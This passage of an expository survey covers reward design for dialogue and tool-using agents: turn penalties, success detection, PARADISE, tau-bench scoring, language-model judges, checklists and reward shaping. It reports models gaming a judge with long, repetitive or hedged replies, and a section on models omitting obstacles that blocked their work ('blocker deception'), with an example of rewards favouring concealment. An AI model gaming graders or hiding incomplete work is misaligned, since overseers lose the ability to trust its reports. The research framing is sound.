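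The method failed on Cambridge restaurants, where the selected bonus lowered success by 2.6 points and shortened conversations by a tenth of a turn. Even under the 14-point reward, the new policy scores worse than the old one, 5.8 points to 6.0. When Ultes and colleagues trained a separate policy for each weight as a check, the curve for this task differed from the one they had relied on. They suspect the cause is how the Gaussian process measures similarity between weights, and suggest setting a minimum weight for success. The check took 9,000 conversations per task, compared with 3,000 for the combined method.

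Choosing a point on the plateau also puts success ahead of length, since it secures nearly all the available success before considering length. The researchers made this judgement without users telling them how much success a shorter conversation was worth.

### One policy for many preferences

Using a single weight per task also means treating everyone who books a restaurant as equally patient. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, trained one network that takes the user's preference $\omega$, a pair of weights for brevity and success, as an input while it is in use. For each action, the network estimates one return for brevity and one for success. The policy takes the action with the highest sum of the two, weighted by $\omega$.

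The new element is the update. Ordinary Q-learning searches only for the best next action, while this program also searches over other preferences $\omega'$:

$$y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*, \omega^*), \qquad (a^*, \omega^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\omega'} \; \omega^\top Q(s', a, \omega')$$

Suppose a user weights success at 0.8 and brevity at 0.2, and the network's current plan for that user has expected returns of 10 for success and −2 for brevity, a weighted total of 7.6. While training on a different preference, the network has found a slower plan with returns of 16 and −5, which would be worth 11.8 to the first user. The new update adopts that plan at once, whereas an update that used only the values stored for this user's own preference would miss it until the program found the plan again. The program also reuses each stored turn to learn about 32 randomly drawn preferences.

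Yang and colleagues' dialogue experiment used the Cambridge restaurant task with the usual 20 points for success, −1 per turn and a 15% error rate. They trained on 3,000 conversations and tested on 5,000, each with a randomly drawn preference. Their method's weighted score averaged 2.65, compared with 2.38 for a version without the search over other preferences and 2.53 and 2.17 for two older multi-objective methods. They report that the differences were statistically significant except the one from the method that scored 2.53. The adaptable policies succeeded more often when the user put more weight on success, while policies trained with one fixed weight performed the same for everyone. The new method had its advantage when success mattered more than brevity.

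The simulated users came with known preferences. Yang and colleagues also devised a way to infer an unknown preference from rewards, but tested it on a navigation puzzle and a Super Mario game, not on dialogue. A real booking system would have to ask callers how patient they are or estimate their patience some other way.

### Pricing a clarifying question

When a request is ambiguous, a language model faces the same choice between asking what the user means and answering straight away. In *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) propose multiplying the quality of the final answer by $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of questions and $\gamma$ is below 1. They argue that without this discount the model could keep asking forever, because every reply makes a correct answer more likely. But their experiments fixed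 the conversation at three steps, so they didn't test whether the discount produces good decisions about when to stop. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) uses the same formula for deciding whether to look up a document before answering, and gives the model estimates of its chance of being right with and without the document.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, instead add a bonus for efficient questioning and pay it only if the final answer is correct. With a base reward $S$, a helpfulness score $H$ between 0 and 1 from a second language model, and a limit of $N$ turns, the reward is

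$$R = S \cdot \mathbb{1}(\text{correct}) \left[ 1 + \mathbb{1}(\text{asked}) \cdot H \cdot \frac{N-n}{N-1} \right]$$

With $N$ set to 5, a correct answer earns $2S$ after one fully helpful question, $1.75S$ after two, and $S$ after five. A wrong answer earns nothing.

As written, the formula also gives just $S$ for a correct answer without a clarifying question, so the first clarifying question earns a bonus even when the request was clear. The trained model's behaviour fits this. On test questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear, it asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. But it answered only 70.5% of the clear ones directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o.

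### Charging every conversation or only the successful ones

These designs differ from the classical reward in what happens after a failure. The usual turn penalty applies to every conversation. The discount and the efficiency bonus reduce only the reward for success. Let $B$ be the bonus, $c$ the cost per turn, $p$ the probability of success, $\bar T$ the average length of all conversations and $\bar T_s$ the average length of the successful ones. With no separate penalty for failure, the expected returns are

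$$\text{always charged: } pB - c\bar T \qquad\qquad \text{charged on success: } p\,(B - c\bar T_s)$$

Penalizing length only in successful conversations removes the gain from giving up, as discounting does, because a failed conversation earns 0 however long it lasts. This works only if every success earns more than 0. With 20 points for success, a penalty of 1 per turn and a limit of 25 turns, a success at turn 23 would earn −3, so the policy would do better to fail. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem because their reward for a correct answer never falls below $S$.

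The choice between guessing and asking changes too. Suppose a guess now would be right with probability $p$ and earn $v$ if right, where $v$ is the bonus minus the cost of the turns so far. A question takes one more turn and raises the probability to $p + \Delta$. When only successes pay for their turns, asking is better if $(p+\Delta)(v-c) > pv$, that is, if

$$\Delta > \frac{pc}{v-c}$$

compared with $c/B$ when every conversation pays. At turn 2 of a conversation with a 20-point bonus, a policy that is 60% sure needs a gain of only 3.5 percentage points, so it asks more readily than under the usual penalty. At turn 12 the order is reversed. A correct guess earns 8 points, which gives an expected return of 4.8. If a question raises the probability from 60% to 68%, success then earns 7 points and the expected return is 4.76, so guessing is slightly better. Under the usual penalty the same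 gain of 8 points is more than enough to justify the question.

The policy guesses because it loses only a possible bonus for a wrong answer. Subtracting 10 points for every failure would lower the threshold at turn 12 from 8.6 to 3.5 percentage points. As long as quitting carries the same 10-point penalty as a wrong answer, the change creates no new reason to quit.

Chen and colleagues observed this kind of rushing when they trained variants of their model on mathematics problems with missing information. With the full reward, the model solved 32.7% of the problems. Without any bonus for how it asked questions, it solved 27.5%. When they rewarded efficiency but not helpfulness, accuracy fell to 25.1% because the model committed to an answer too early, even though it earned the efficiency reward only when its answer was correct. Rewarding helpfulness alone produced the longest conversations,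 at 2.63 turns compared with 1.80 for the full reward.

### Setting a budget instead of a price

A designer may find it easier to say how many questions are acceptable than how many points each one should cost. Rajput and Vogelstein (2026), in *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, trained a seven-billion-parameter coding model to solve as much of each task as possible while keeping the average number of questions within a budget $d$. During training, an adjustable penalty $\lambda$ takes the place of a fixed price. After each batch of conversations, the program updates it according to the average number of questions $\bar q$:

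$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.1\,(\bar q - d)$$

The penalty rises while the model asks more questions than the budget allows and falls while it asks fewer, but never drops below zero. A simulated user answers the questions. The program counts individual questions rather than turns because the model could otherwise get around the budget by putting several questions in one message.

Rajput and Vogelstein tested the models on 417 programming tasks with deliberately ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions. Before training, the model asked 0.86 questions per task and its code passed 69.0% of the tests on average. In two training runs with a budget of 0.75 questions per task, the pass rate rose by 5.8 and 7.1 percentage points, and the models asked fewer questions than before training. A budget of 1 gave gains of 7.4 and 8.7 points, and larger budgets brought no further improvement.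 With a budget of 0.5, the pass rate was about the same as before training, and with 0.25 or 0 it was lower.

Only part of the improvement came from better decisions about asking. The models with the largest budgets, which the penalty barely affected, also wrote better code than the untrained model. Rajput and Vogelstein found a gain of 7.1 points even among tasks where the untrained and the trained model had each asked exactly one question. The budget limits the average number of questions per task, so a model can ask fewer on easy tasks and more on descriptions with several defects. The models trained with tight budgets did this without being instructed to.

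### When success and total reward disagree

The weight also matters when comparing finished models. *One More Turn, Less Regret* awards 1 point for identifying what the user meant and subtracts penalties for tokens and poor questions. A model's regret is the difference between its average score and that of a strong but imperfect reference planner, which works with the same possible meanings, questions and penalties. To make tasks comparable, the benchmark divides the regret by the amount the planner gains over the best immediate answer. A result of 0 means the model matches the planner, and 1 means it does no better than answering at once.

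Llama 4 Scout and GPT 4.1 identified the user's meaning about equally often, in 79.5% and 79.3% of conversations. But Scout asked 2.1 questions on average and had a total score of 0.44, while GPT 4.1 asked 1.2 and scored 0.66. Scout's normalised regret was 0.97, so the deductions for asking questions cancelled nearly everything it gained from them. K2Think V2 succeeded more often than Qwen 3.5 Flash, 74.5% against 71.1%, yet scored −4.24 against Qwen's 0.57, mainly because the deductions for its tokens were more than four times the value of a correct answer.

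Scout and GPT 4.1 are so close in success that almost any penalty for length would put GPT 4.1 ahead. K2Think V2, by contrast, has a real advantage in success, so its rank depends on the per-token penalty the designers choose. *One More Turn, Less Regret* acknowledges that high-stakes uses may call for extra confirmation instead of the shortest conversation.

### When people prefer a longer conversation

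All these designs assume that users would rather finish sooner, but a set of studies at Google suggests that this depends on the subject. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), people discussed their own health questions with chatbots. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. One liked not having to work out how much information to give, and another compared the exchange to talking to a doctor.

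In the largest study, 130 people used both an ordinary chatbot and one trained to ask about their situation. Conversations averaged 3.69 turns with the ordinary chatbot and 4.51 with the other, which participants judged more helpful and better tailored to them. A turn penalty would have penalized it for the extra turns. The difference in length came from people who wanted to know the cause of a symptom, whose conversations averaged 4.96 turns instead of 3.29. Length did not differ significantly for other health questions.

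The result does not clearly show that users prefer longer conversations. When Sayres and colleagues asked for a direct comparison, participants were neutral about which chatbot was more efficient and which they would choose next time. The questioning chatbot also showed its best answer so far in a separate column, so participants did not have to wait for an answer, and the layout itself may have influenced the ratings.

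Huang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?*, varied conversation length by having 24 people put questions to chatbots that asked zero, three, five or seven questions of their own before answering. On topics that invite discussion, such as whether any bad situation can be turned into a good one, average satisfaction on a five-point scale was 3.64 with no questions and 4.33 with seven, but slightly lower with three or five than with none. On simple requests, such as where to watch a particular series, satisfaction was highest, at 4.36, when the chatbot answered immediately. Only eight people used each of the longer versions, and outside raters who read the conversations saw little difference in quality.

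In Chen and colleagues' small user study, eight members of the research group made blind comparisons of models on mathematics problems with a missing premise. They preferred the model trained to ask questions in 52% of comparisons and an ordinary reasoning model in 20%. The preferred model needed 1.2 turns, compared with 2.6 for the other, but it was also right almost twice as often, so the preference may have had little to do with brevity.

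Some participants in Huang and colleagues' study said their preference depended on the occasion. They wanted a direct answer when they were in a hurry and a conversation when their situation was complicated. Even a weight fitted to one person would therefore sometimes be wrong.

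## How success is measured, and what the measure misses

A bonus for success is useful only if the program can detect which conversations succeeded. The air-travel system of Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert counted a conversation as a success once it had shown the user any data. If it misheard Boston as Austin and listed flights to Austin, it still avoided the penalty for failure. Its cost formula also had no term for wrong answers, so asking the user to confirm the city could only have raised the total.

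### Assigned goals and users' opinions

A stricter test compares the conversation with a goal set in advance. Simulated users already have such a goal, and researchers give paid test users a written one, such as getting the phone number of a cheap restaurant in the north of the city. The conversation succeeds if the system offers a restaurant that fits and supplies every detail the task requires. This test detects a wrong city or cuisine, but it works only when someone has assigned the goal, because there is no record of what an ordinary caller wanted.

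The test can be unfair to the system even with paid users. *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (Su, Gašić and Young, 2018) describes a caller who forgot to ask for a phone number that the task required. The caller considered the conversation a success, but the comparison with the assigned goal recorded a failure. *Learning from Real Users* (Su, Vandyke and colleagues, 2015) reports that paid users depart from their task at least 20% of the time, because they have no real need for the information. A policy trained on labels from this comparison can lose its bonus for conversations it handled properly.

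Researchers can instead ask the user whether the dialogue succeeded. The Cambridge University group behind both papers asked callers whether they had found all the information they were looking for. But testers who forget half of their task will still answer yes, and some worry that answering no will affect their payment. Real users may be too polite to complain, or may hang up as soon as they have what they need. Callers also can't report an error they haven't noticed yet, such as a wrong phone number.

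The group's first remedy was to train only on conversations where the caller's answer matched the result of the comparison with the assigned goal. They needed about 850 conversations to get 500 usable ones, so they discarded roughly 40%. The filter also requires an assigned goal, so it can't be applied to a system in public use.

### Predicting success from the conversation

In 2015 Su and colleagues replaced the filter with a recurrent neural network, which processes a conversation turn by turn and then labels it a success or a failure. At each turn the network receives the turn number, the belief state, the system's action and the system's best guess at what the user did. It is trained on simulated conversations labeled by goal matching. Simulated users never forget part of their goal, so the system meets the goal exactly when it supplies everything they ask for. The researchers expected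 the network to learn to check whether the system had supplied everything the user asked for, a test that also works for callers whose goals nobody knows.

With 18,000 training conversations, the network labelled more than 93% of simulated test conversations correctly. The group then trained three policies on paid callers using the filter and three using the network. In 300 further conversations per method, callers rated 89.5% of those with the network-trained policies successful, and 84.9% of those with the filter-trained policies. The standard errors were 1.7 and 2.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Still, the network-trained policies did at least as well, and their training didn't discard any conversations or use the callers' assigned goals.

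This predictor can miss failures caused by misheard input because its information about the user comes from the speech recogniser. If the system confidently mistakes Thai for Turkish and the caller doesn't object, the conversation looks like a success. Length is another likely source of error. In the simulated data, most failures ran to the 30-turn limit, whereas real callers gave up at many different points. A network trained on simulated failures may therefore treat a short failed call as a success.

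The 2018 system by Su and colleagues learned directly from callers, using a Gaussian process to estimate the probability that each conversation had succeeded. After an initial period, it asked the caller whether the conversation had succeeded only if that probability was between 15% and 85%, and its statistical model allowed for mistaken answers. Over three training runs with 2,550 conversations in total, it asked 454 times and otherwise relied on its own prediction.

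Those predictions agreed with the callers' ratings 95% of the time, but labelling every conversation a success would have agreed 90% of the time, because callers rated 1,892 of them as successes and only 204 as failures. The predictor identified only 52% of the failures, and the policy received its bonus for the other hundred or so. Failures also become rarer as a policy improves, which leaves the predictor fewer examples of them to learn from.

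Between the 500th and the 850th training conversation, callers still rated 90.9% of the policies' conversations successful, compared with 87.1% for policies that had learned from every caller's answer. The difference was statistically significant, but both figures come from callers' answers, and the work was prompted by how unreliable such answers are.

### PARADISE: estimating satisfaction

A caller may get the right information and still dislike the conversation. Marilyn Walker and colleagues proposed the PARADISE framework in 1997 to estimate a user's satisfaction with a conversation from its features, including task success, speech recognition and length. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Dialogue Strategy Selection* (2000), Walker used PARADISE to train ELVIS, a system that reads out email over the telephone.

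In the first stage 73 people held 219 conversations with a version of ELVIS that tried out different strategies at random. After each one they filled in a survey about matters such as the pace, how well ELVIS had understood them and whether they would use it regularly. Walker added up the answers and used linear regression to find the features that best predicted the total:

$$\text{Performance} = 0.27\,\text{Comp} + 0.54\,\text{MRS} - 0.09\,\text{BargeIn} + 0.15\,\text{Rejection}$$

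Comp is 1 if the user believed they had completed the task and 0 otherwise. MRS is a score for how well the system recognised the user's speech, BargeIn is the rate at which the user interrupted, and Rejection is the rate at which the system rejected an utterance because its confidence was too low. Walker put all the features on a common scale first, so the weights show that recognition counted twice as much as completion. The number of turns and the elapsed time were also candidates, but neither is in the formula. This gives little support to a fixed penalty per turn, though it doesn't prove users were indifferent to length, since long conversations often have poor recognition too.

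The performance value of each conversation was then used as the reward at the end of that conversation, and Q-learning chose among the strategies. The resulting policy asked for one piece of information at a time instead of letting the user take the initiative. In a test with six new users and 18 conversations, it performed significantly better than the random version.

Walker counted a dialogue as successful if the user believed they had completed the task. Users had also written down the information they found, so she could have checked their answers against a key, but she used their belief because it had predicted satisfaction better in earlier work. So if a user wrote down the wrong meeting room but was confident it was right, the dialogue still counted as a success.

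*Reward Function Learning for Dialogue Management* (El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin, 2012) reports two objections to measuring performance as a weighted sum of task completion and costs. Lars Bo Larsen argued in 2003 that neither theory nor experiment justified this formula. It is also hard to use while a system is learning from live calls, because a program often cannot determine whether the user completed the task.

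Walker's paper, which predates Larsen's critique, partly answers each objection. She repeatedly fitted the formula to 90% of the conversations and tested it on the remaining 10%, where it explained 38% of the variation in satisfaction, about the same as in the data used for fitting. The formula therefore partly predicts satisfaction in new conversations with ELVIS, but the test didn't cover other systems or policies unlike those in the data. On the second objection, Walker points out that once the formula exists, users no longer need to fill in the survey, and that a later version might use only automatic measurements. The ELVIS version still needed users to report whether they had completed the task, and someone to score recognition by comparing recordings with the system's output by hand.

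The positive weight on rejections also suggests that a formula can predict satisfaction well and still be a bad reward. MRS already takes rejections into account, so the weight describes only how satisfaction varies with rejections among conversations with the same recognition score. If the formula were used as a reward, though, it would encourage a policy to reject more of what users say. ELVIS could not exploit this directly because it had a fixed rule for rejecting utterances.

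El Asri and colleagues preferred to have experts score each conversation from −1 to 1 and to derive the rewards from those scores. Experts can notice faults that don't show up in the logged features, but they have to be paid, and they too have to infer what the caller wanted.

### Checking the final database

An agent that changes orders or flights leaves a record that a program can inspect. In tau-bench, Yao and colleagues compute the reward as a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

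$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

The first is 1 if the final database matches the one that the correct actions would produce. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required piece of text. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If the shop allows only the return or only the exchange, the customer will choose whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the database and the strings "54.04" and "41.64" appear in its messages.

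The check is quick and doesn't involve judging the agent's wording. But it requires every task to have exactly one right outcome, so Yao and colleagues revised the customers' instructions until they could find no ambiguity. They acknowledge that a reward of 1 may not mean the agent really succeeded. For example, an agent that returns the bottle without first getting the customer's confirmation breaks the shop's rules but still leaves the database correct.

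An audit of ten agent benchmarks found a wider gap. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that some tau-bench tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a ticket whose terms forbid it. The agent should refuse, which leaves the database as it was, and so does an agent that does nothing at all. They measured what two useless agents would score:

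| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks in Yao and colleagues' tests, fewer than an agent that does nothing. An agent that outputs the whole database passes slightly more than the one that does nothing, because a few tasks require only text that appears somewhere in the database.

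The idle agent looks even better on tau-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent passes a task in all of $k$ separate attempts. GPT-4o's score falls as $k$ grows, while the idle agent's stays at 38% because its result on a given task never varies.

Zhu and colleagues tested the scoring but did not train a policy on it. Doing nothing fails the other 62% of the airline tasks, so training on the whole set would still favor acting. The flaw matters on the impossible tasks. If GRPO compares eight attempts at one of them, an attempt that looks up the ticket, finds the rule and explains the refusal earns 1, and so does an attempt that ends without a word. Both get the same advantage, so training does not favor explaining the refusal. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks report the scores of trivial agents and use outcomes too complex to match by accident.

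### Language models as judges

In many conversations, such as those that give advice, there is no database to check success against. Researchers can have a second language model grade the replies, but the policy may learn to get high grades without giving good replies. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. Another copy of the same model graded each line, giving up to one point for matching the meaning of what the person had said and up to one more for including all the same information.

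During training, the judge's total score rose to about 1.4 out of 2, and to about 1.8 when the model reasoned before writing. Two people then compared 100 of each model's lines with the human originals without knowing which was which. The model's lines won 36.5% of these comparisons before training and none after training against the judge, with or without reasoning.

The trained models found several ways to raise their scores. They wrote very long replies, repeated recent lines word for word, confirmed details that didn't need it and asked unnecessary questions. Some put several alternative replies in parentheses, much like the agent that outputs all the data. Filters stopped some of the simpler tricks, but a reward based on length led to new ones.

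The judge had looked acceptable beforehand. On both criteria, its scores correlated above 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model whose scores correlated above 0.5 with human ratings. But such a check covers only the replies in the sample, while training steers the model towards replies that the judge overrates. Gandhi and colleagues found that the tricks worked less well on Claude, which was too expensive to use in training. A stronger judge might therefore help, though a model trained against Claude could have learned to exploit different weaknesses.

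Reasoning did not cause the failure. When the researchers replaced the judge with a reward for reasoning that made the person's actual reply more probable, the model won 49.75% of comparisons with the human lines, close to parity. The experiment shows that a judge's scores can rise steadily while the quality they are meant to measure collapses, but it is only indirect evidence about customer-service agents because the task was to imitate people in small talk.

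### Checklists

One remedy is to ask the judge narrower questions. In *CM2*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read recorded conversations between users and tool-using agents and write a list of yes-or-no items for each turn. In one example, a van costs more than the user's $500 target, and the assistant passes the item only if it offers at least one way to lower the cost and does not go on to write a caption. Each item includes examples of failure and a reference to its evidence in the recorded conversation, and it may depend on an earlier item.

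The items for a turn have weights that add up to 1. With the final settings, the reward for a conversation of $L$ turns is the average weight of the items passed:

$$R = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{t=1}^{L} \sum_{c} w_{t,c}\, x_{t,c}$$

$x_{t,c}$ is 1 if the agent satisfies item $c$ in turn $t$ after satisfying the items that $c$ depends on, and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies every item in the first of two turns, and items worth 0.6 in the second, scores 0.8. Extra politeness or length doesn't raise the score unless it satisfies another item. Yes-or-no answers also vary less between runs than open-ended scores do, which matters because GRPO divides by the spread within a group and can turn a small random difference into a large advantage.

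Training on checklists raised the average tau2-bench score of an eight-billion-parameter model, which had already learned from examples, from 18.6% to 26.8%. Training it further to imitate the same conversations instead gave a score of 18.4%. The benchmark does not use the checklist judge, so the model had learned more than how to satisfy that judge. The comparison does not include training with a judge that gives one overall score, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the checklist format.

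The judge still makes errors. Zhang and colleagues think these errors explain why training collapsed sooner when they rewarded single turns or steps instead of the whole conversation. The lists are also incomplete because each one comes from a single recorded conversation. An agent that solves the problem in another way may fail some items, and a harmful action that nobody listed does not lower its score.

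### Obstacles that go unreported

Graders often rely on an agent's own account of its work, and current models sometimes leave out what went wrong. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two new models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "blocker deception". Adding instructions to Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions.

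A reward for completed tasks could encourage an agent to hide that its work is incomplete. Suppose a missing file makes a task impossible, success is worth 20 points, and the grader overlooks the gap 10% of the time when the agent doesn't mention it. An agent that reports the missing file earns 0 points, while one that submits incomplete work without mentioning the file earns 2 on average. The designer could remove the advantage of silence by giving at least 2 points for an honest report, or by subtracting at least 2.23 points whenever the grader discovers a concealed gap.

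It is unknown whether such a reward caused the omissions in GPT-6.2. Learning to write less may also have led the model to drop the sentence about the missing file, since OpenAI says both models use fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training copies of the same model with and without credit for reporting obstacles, while keeping the pressure towards short answers constant.

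## Rewards for individual turns

A reward given at the end of a conversation does not show which turns led to it. *Goal-oriented Dialogue Policy Learning from Failures* (Lu, Zhang and Chen, 2019) includes a failed conversation with a system that sells cinema tickets. The user asks for tickets to *Zootopia*. The system asks what time the user wants to go and in which city, and the user answers both. The system then asks which film the user wants, although the user has already named it, and repeats the question six times before the conversation fails.

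The reward here is −40 for failure and −1 for each turn, so the ten system actions have a return of about −50. A policy-gradient method that weights every action by this return discourages the question about the city as much as the last question about the film. If the method counts only the rewards that follow each action, it discourages the useful question about the time (−49) more than the last question about the film (−41), because the question about the time came earlier and more turn penalties followed it.

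Beside the failed conversation, Lu and colleagues print a successful one in which the system asks the same questions about time and city, so those two questions get credit from one conversation and blame from the other. But the successful conversation also opens with a needless question about the film, which gets credit for the sale. Credit can offset blame only if some conversations succeed, and few do early in training. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "honorable failures" for attempts in which an agent asks the right questions but then fails to carry out the task. Under GRPO, the good questions in these attempts get no credit.

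One remedy keeps the reward unchanged and estimates each turn's share of it more accurately. *Turn-PPO* (2025) trains a critic that predicts the remaining return at every turn. A turn gets credit if the conversation then goes better than the critic predicted. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) compares ways of dividing the final reward among the turns, including random shares and shares chosen by a second language model. Other methods add new rewards for individual turns, but this can change which policy is best.

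### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that never changes the best policy. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which roughly measures how promising the state is. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

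Over a conversation that passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the final state has a potential of 0, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy does not affect the opening state, so this term shifts every policy's expected return by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves a version of this for language-model agents with a limited number of steps, although its experiments set the potential to zero everywhere.

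Suppose a booking system has three slots (area, food and price), and each filled slot adds 5 points to the potential. Without discounting, the system earns 5 points for each question that fills a slot, earns nothing for repeating an answered question, and loses all 15 points on the final action. These rewards sum to zero, but the learner gets a signal immediately after each useful question.

A plain bonus is never subtracted later in the conversation. Suppose the designer adds 2 points per question to the usual reward of 20 points for success and −1 per turn. A policy that asks three questions and then books earns 20 − 4 + 6 = 22 points. A policy that asks questions for all 25 turns and never books earns 50 − 25 = 25. The best policy asks 24 questions, books on the last turn and earns 20 − 25 + 48 = 43.

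The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, riding away would have lost whatever riding closer had gained.

Rewarding each piece of information only once prevents endless questioning, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that one-time bonuses can still change which policy scores best. If each newly filled slot earns 2 points and each turn loses 1, the policy gains a point by asking about a slot that has no effect on success. Ng and colleagues proved that only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every decision process.

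The guarantee also limits what shaping can do. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learner makes the same updates whether it receives the shaping rewards or starts with the potentials added to its Q-values, so shaping helps only as much as a better initial guess would. Shaping has no effect on basic GRPO, which compares the total rewards of whole attempts. All attempts at a task start from the same state, so shaping adds the same constant to each total, and subtracting the group mean removes it.

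### Two early methods for dialogue

According to Klassen, a good potential approximates the best return obtainable from each state, which is hard to write down by hand. Su, Vandyke and colleagues (2015), in *Reward Shaping with Recurrent Neural Networks for Speeding up On-Line Policy Learning*, trained a network to supply one for a restaurant system, with the usual 20 points for success and −1 per turn. The network outputs a number $r_t$ at every turn, and training makes these numbers add up to the return $R$ of the conversation by minimising

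$$\Big(R - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big)^2$$

The researchers then used $r_t$ as the potential. This is a slightly odd choice, because the values of $r_t$ add up to the return and so measure what each turn contributed, while a potential should measure how good the current state is. But a poor potential only slows learning, as long as its final value is zero.

Su and colleagues trained the networks on 18,000 simulated conversations, but the best type did about as well with 1,000. During the first 1,000 conversations of simulated policy training, the shaped policy learned faster than both a policy without shaping and one with a handwritten potential, which required knowing the user's goal. When policies learned from scratch over 400 conversations with paid callers, the shaped ones again earned more reward early on, averaged over three policies.

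Lu and colleagues dealt with the shortage of successful conversations by creating new ones from failed ones. In the failed *Zootopia* conversation, the system found out the film, the time and the city. Their first method, trimming, cuts the conversation off at that point, which removes the later repetitions, and stores it as a success for an imaginary user who wanted only that much. The reward is 1 point for each item, compared with 80 for a real sale, so that the policy does not learn to stop at partial success.

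Their second method, stitching, keeps the same opening and attaches the end of a successful conversation, where the system asks for the date, cinema and number of tickets, then buys them. It joins two pieces only if both have reached the same partial goal and their belief states are similar. When the researchers made the similarity test very loose, the policy never became good.

In the hardest test, the learner started without examples to imitate and could store only 1,000 experiences instead of 100,000. It completed no tasks with standard methods of replaying stored experience, but reached success rates above 50% with either trimming or stitching. Under easier conditions, trimming and stitching sped up learning, but all the methods compared eventually produced policies of similar quality.

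### When per-turn rewards lower performance

Individual turns are easy to reward when an agent uses tools, because a program can compare each tool call with a reference solution. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) tried this on the airline tasks of tau-bench in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*. They gave 1 point for a call that matched the solution exactly, 0.5 to 0.99 for a partial match, 0.3 for looking something up and 0.1 for any other change to the database. They subtracted 0.1 points for an error and 0.2 for a duplicate call.

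They trained with MT-GRPO, a variant of GRPO that compares attempts at each turn position as well as on their final outcome. The table shows the results for a 30-billion-parameter model after this training, on 50 separate tasks from tau2-bench with four trials each.

| Training | Steps | Trials passed | Tasks passed in all four trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 58.0% | not reported |
| Outcome reward only, basic GRPO | 480 | 54.0% | 30% |
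| Outcome reward only, MT-GRPO | 60 | 68.0% | 44% |
| First per-turn rewards, MT-GRPO | 187 | 54.0% | 28% |
| First per-turn rewards, revised formula | 251 | 56.5% | 32% |
| Calibrated per-turn rewards | not reported | 69.5% | 53% |

The first per-turn rewards left the model 14 points behind the best outcome-only run and 4 points below where it had started. To find out why, Modecrua and colleagues analysed 5,952 training conversations. Lookups were equally common in successful and failed attempts, so rewarding them did not help distinguish the two. The reward added an average of only +0.05 to a lookup's advantage, while the outcome of a failed attempt contributed about −0.87. Overall, the advantages for lookups averaged −0.65. Training therefore discouraged lookups, which the reward was meant to encourage and the agent needs to do its job.

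Their repair has two parts. First, they set the reward for each type of action according to how strongly it correlates with success, check whether the resulting advantages have the intended sign, and repeat this two or three times. Lookups now earned 0, and database changes that were not in the solution lost 0.1 points. Second, they discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per turn and multiply the separate outcome advantage by 0.3 so that it no longer outweighs everything else.

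Modecrua and colleagues attribute only 5% of the 14-point gap, or 0.7 points, to advantages with the wrong sign. They attribute 70% to a lower learning rate and 25% to updates spent on uninformative turns. The length of training also differed. The best outcome-only run stopped after 60 steps, and in the same kind of training a smaller model got markedly worse after step 70. The other outcome-only run, which used basic GRPO for 480 steps, ended at 54%, the same as the run with the first per-turn rewards. A fair test of the reward would keep the learning rate, the number of steps and the algorithm the same.

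The repaired version beat the best outcome-only run by 1.5 points, which is three of the 200 trials and could easily be chance. The share of tasks passed all four times rose from 44% to 53%, which is more encouraging, though it is based on only 50 tasks.

### Why tool-use training collapses

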